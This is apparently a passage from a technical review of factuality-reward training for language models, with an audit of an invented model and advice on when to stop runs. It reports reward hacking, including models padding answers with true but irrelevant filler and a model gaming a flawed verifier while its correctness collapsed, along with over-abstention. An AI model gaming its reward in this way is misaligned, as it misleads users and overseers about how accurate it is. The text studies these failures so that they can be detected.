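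KnowRL and FAITH fail when a prompt asks for a long answer. KnowRL's factuality term looks up Wikipedia pages by title, which an open-ended question doesn't supply, and the model never writes the tags that earn the format reward. FAITH's reward model was trained on labels that mark an answer correct if the reference answer contains it, so part of an answer can earn full credit. FAITH's biographies had already shrunk to three words in the supervised stage, which used short reference answers, so the labels don't explain their length.

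FactGRPO's weakness is filler, or true claims that don't address the prompt. When Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model from their first run said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. The response had a smoothed precision of 0.93. A similar request about Rangi Te Kanawa produced facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, and that response scored 0.67.

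Amatya and colleagues counted filler claims in the models' answers and found that the reward rose with their number. They did not insert filler as a controlled test, but the formula shows that doing so can raise the reward. An answer with 8 of 10 claims supported earns 8/11, or 0.73, plus a relevance bonus of 0.1 if the judge prefers it to the reference, for a total of 0.83. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the first term to 18/21, or 0.86, so the padded answer earns more even if it loses the bonus.

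The counts don't show that training taught the model to use this trick. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, the lowest rate among the methods that wrote long answers (the highest was 46%). On the fact-seeking instructions, however, FactGRPO's precision without the filter was slightly above the untrained model's (62.4% against 61.8%), and with the filter it was slightly below (47.1% against 49.1%), though neither difference is significant.

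### An audit of one invented model

Suppose training raises a model's precision on long answers from 60% to 80%. The table shows eight further checks, with invented figures.

| Check | Before | After | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, training verifier | 24 of 40 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | The apparent gain |
| 1. Precision, separate verifier | 24 of 40 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | Half the gain was specific to the training verifier |
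| 2. Supported and unsupported claims | 24 and 16 | 8 and 2 | The model dropped more true claims than false ones |
| 3. Claims both supported and relevant | 20 of 40 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | On-topic precision did not improve |
| 4. Win rate against the starting model | 50% | 32% | The answers became less useful |
| 5. Short questions: right, wrong, declined | 30, 60, 10 | 15, 15, 70 | The model stopped giving half its right answers |
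| 6. Average confidence and accuracy when it answers | 55% and 33% | 90% and 50% | Overconfidence grew |
| 7. Instruction following and mathematics | 80 and 70 | 70 and 70 | One unrelated skill declined |
| 8. Precision, corrected by human checks | 72% | 78% | The gain is 6 points instead of 20 |

**Separate verifier and judge.** Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used a different verifier and a different judge for evaluation than for training. This catches errors specific to one model, but both verifiers followed the VeriScore procedure, which gives credit for filler. A second verifier should therefore also use different evidence or rules.

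The invented model lost 16 true claims and 14 false ones, whereas Binary RAR removed almost only false claims from biographies. F1@K can hide this difference because, unlike the raw counts, it depends on K. The invented model's score falls from 0.75 to 0.53 with K = 20, but rises from 0.75 to 0.89 with K = 8.

A relevance filter removes facts about the wrong subject. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) uses another test, which checks each sentence against the question alone and removes trivially true ones. For example, the statement that Emmy Noether was a mathematician adds nothing if that fact is already in the question.

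**Win rate.** A judge that compares whole answers can detect vagueness that claim counts miss, but it is a poor test of truth. In an example from Chen and colleagues, correcting a factual error raised a judge's score by only 0.1 on a 0-to-10 scale. When they trained Qwen3-8B on the judge's score alone, the model's hallucination rate on long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%.

**Abstention.** The invented model's accuracy on the questions it attempts rises from 33% to 50%, although it gives half as many right answers. Auditors should also test the model with an answer required for every question, to distinguish lost knowledge from reluctance to answer. After Binary RAR training, accuracy on attempted PopQA questions rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but accuracy when the model had to answer every question hardly changed.

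Overall accuracy can also mislead by rising while a model gives more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, Amatya and colleagues' FactGRPO model answered 5.2% of all questions correctly, compared with 3.4% for the untrained model. But it declined only 41.4% of them instead of 81.2%, so the share it answered wrongly rose from 15.4% to 53.4%.

**Calibration.** A model that attempts fewer questions may still be overconfident in the answers it gives. In the invented model, the gap between average confidence and accuracy widens from 22 points to 40. Auditors should also measure calibration on unfamiliar subjects, because models trained with RLCR were much less well calibrated on those than on their training tasks.

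**Unrelated skills.** Chen and colleagues used ten benchmarks of chat, instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and code. Factuality training affected the two open-ended chat tests most, while reasoning and code changed little. An audit limited to mathematics and code could miss the damage to open-ended chat. The audit should also include the measures of variety described in the previous section.

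**Human checks.** Two of the replication's authors independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with each other on whether web evidence supported a claim 78% of the time. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections. If the separate verifier in the table made errors at these rates, the corrected precision would be

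before: 0.60 × 0.97 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.72

after: 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.78

The correction assumes that the verifier's error rates are the same before and after training. But training may have taught the model to write the claims that the verifier wrongly accepts, so an auditor should sample claims from both models. The relevance filter also needs checking, since the annotators agreed with only 55% of its removals. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did no human validation because of its cost.

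### When to stop a run

Chen and colleagues' rule is to stop a training run when a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) has lost more than 10% on any general benchmark. Anyone who adopts this rule has to decide whether 10% means a relative drop or percentage points. For example, Qwen3-4B started at 12.6 on the chat benchmark ArenaHard. A relative rule would stop the run after a loss of about 1.3 points, which could be noise, while a rule in percentage points would let the score fall to 2.6.

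The rule also takes effect only after performance has dropped. In Chen and colleagues' report, the 8B VeriScore model had already lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score. They also used the same ten benchmarks to decide when to stop training and to make the final comparison, so the reported scores aren't a fully independent test. Keeping a few benchmarks out of the stopping decision would solve this.

General benchmarks can't show whether the reward still tracks the truth. The clearest warning is a rising reward alongside a flat or falling held-out measure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows this in a controlled GRPO experiment with a flawed verifier. The share of test responses the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same changes appeared in all five runs, each of which sampled only 320 training responses. At the start,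 56.2% of the responses the verifier accepted were already wrong, which probably made correctness fall faster than it would in an ordinary run.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows the gap at every step by training a 4-billion-parameter model against degraded verifiers while an exact verifier scores the same responses. Long factual answers have no exact verifier, so a designer has to check them at intervals with one that is better than the training verifier but still imperfect. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three judges score responses to 300 test prompts every 25 steps. In all four main runs, the training verifier's score peaked at or just before the last checkpoint, so it was no use for deciding when to stop. When the model was trained against the weak verifier, the panel's score peaked around the middle of training.

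Panels are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses to each question.
2. Measure the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these responses with the rubric in the prompt.
3. Measure it again without the rubric, and subtract the first figure from the second.

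If the averages are −1.0 with the rubric and −1.4 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it would write if it could see it. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. But the gap can't measure anything the rubric leaves out. With the strong verifier, it kept closing until the end of training, even though judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the original model in medicine.

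A single bad checkpoint is weak evidence because the measurements are noisy. Amatya and colleagues evaluated one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts and got scores 1.5 points apart. A practical rule is to score the same held-out prompts at every checkpoint, stop after several checkpoints without improvement, and keep the best one. If the reward at four checkpoints is 0.62, 0.70, 0.76 and 0.81, and held-out precision is 58%, 64%, 63% and 59%, the second checkpoint is the best.

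### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's testing and safety measures. Its section on data and training says that reinforcement learning teaches the company's reasoning models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. The section doesn't name a reward for factuality, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI scores factual answers as right or wrong, by the share of true claims, or by stated confidence.

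Published hallucination rates are easier to find, but the ones below come from secondary sources. According to the news site AIgazine, OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking reports that 0.8% of its claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, as judged by a grading model with web access. The site describes the improvement as roughly 30 to 40%. That fits the fall in major errors from GPT-5.1 Thinking, which had a rate of 8.8%, but the reduction is 21% compared with GPT-5 Thinking, which had a rate of 7.3%.

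*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party guide to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 economically relevant domains. The remaining 30% or so could be wrong answers, refusals or both. The guide does report the rate of incorrect answers on a multilingual test, which was 12.1%, the lowest of the models compared.

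Readers cannot tell from these figures which training reward was used. A lower error rate could come from a factuality reward, more frequent abstention, web search or a model that knows more. To tell these causes apart, readers would need the developer to publish the reward, along with claim counts and abstention rates from before and after training with it.
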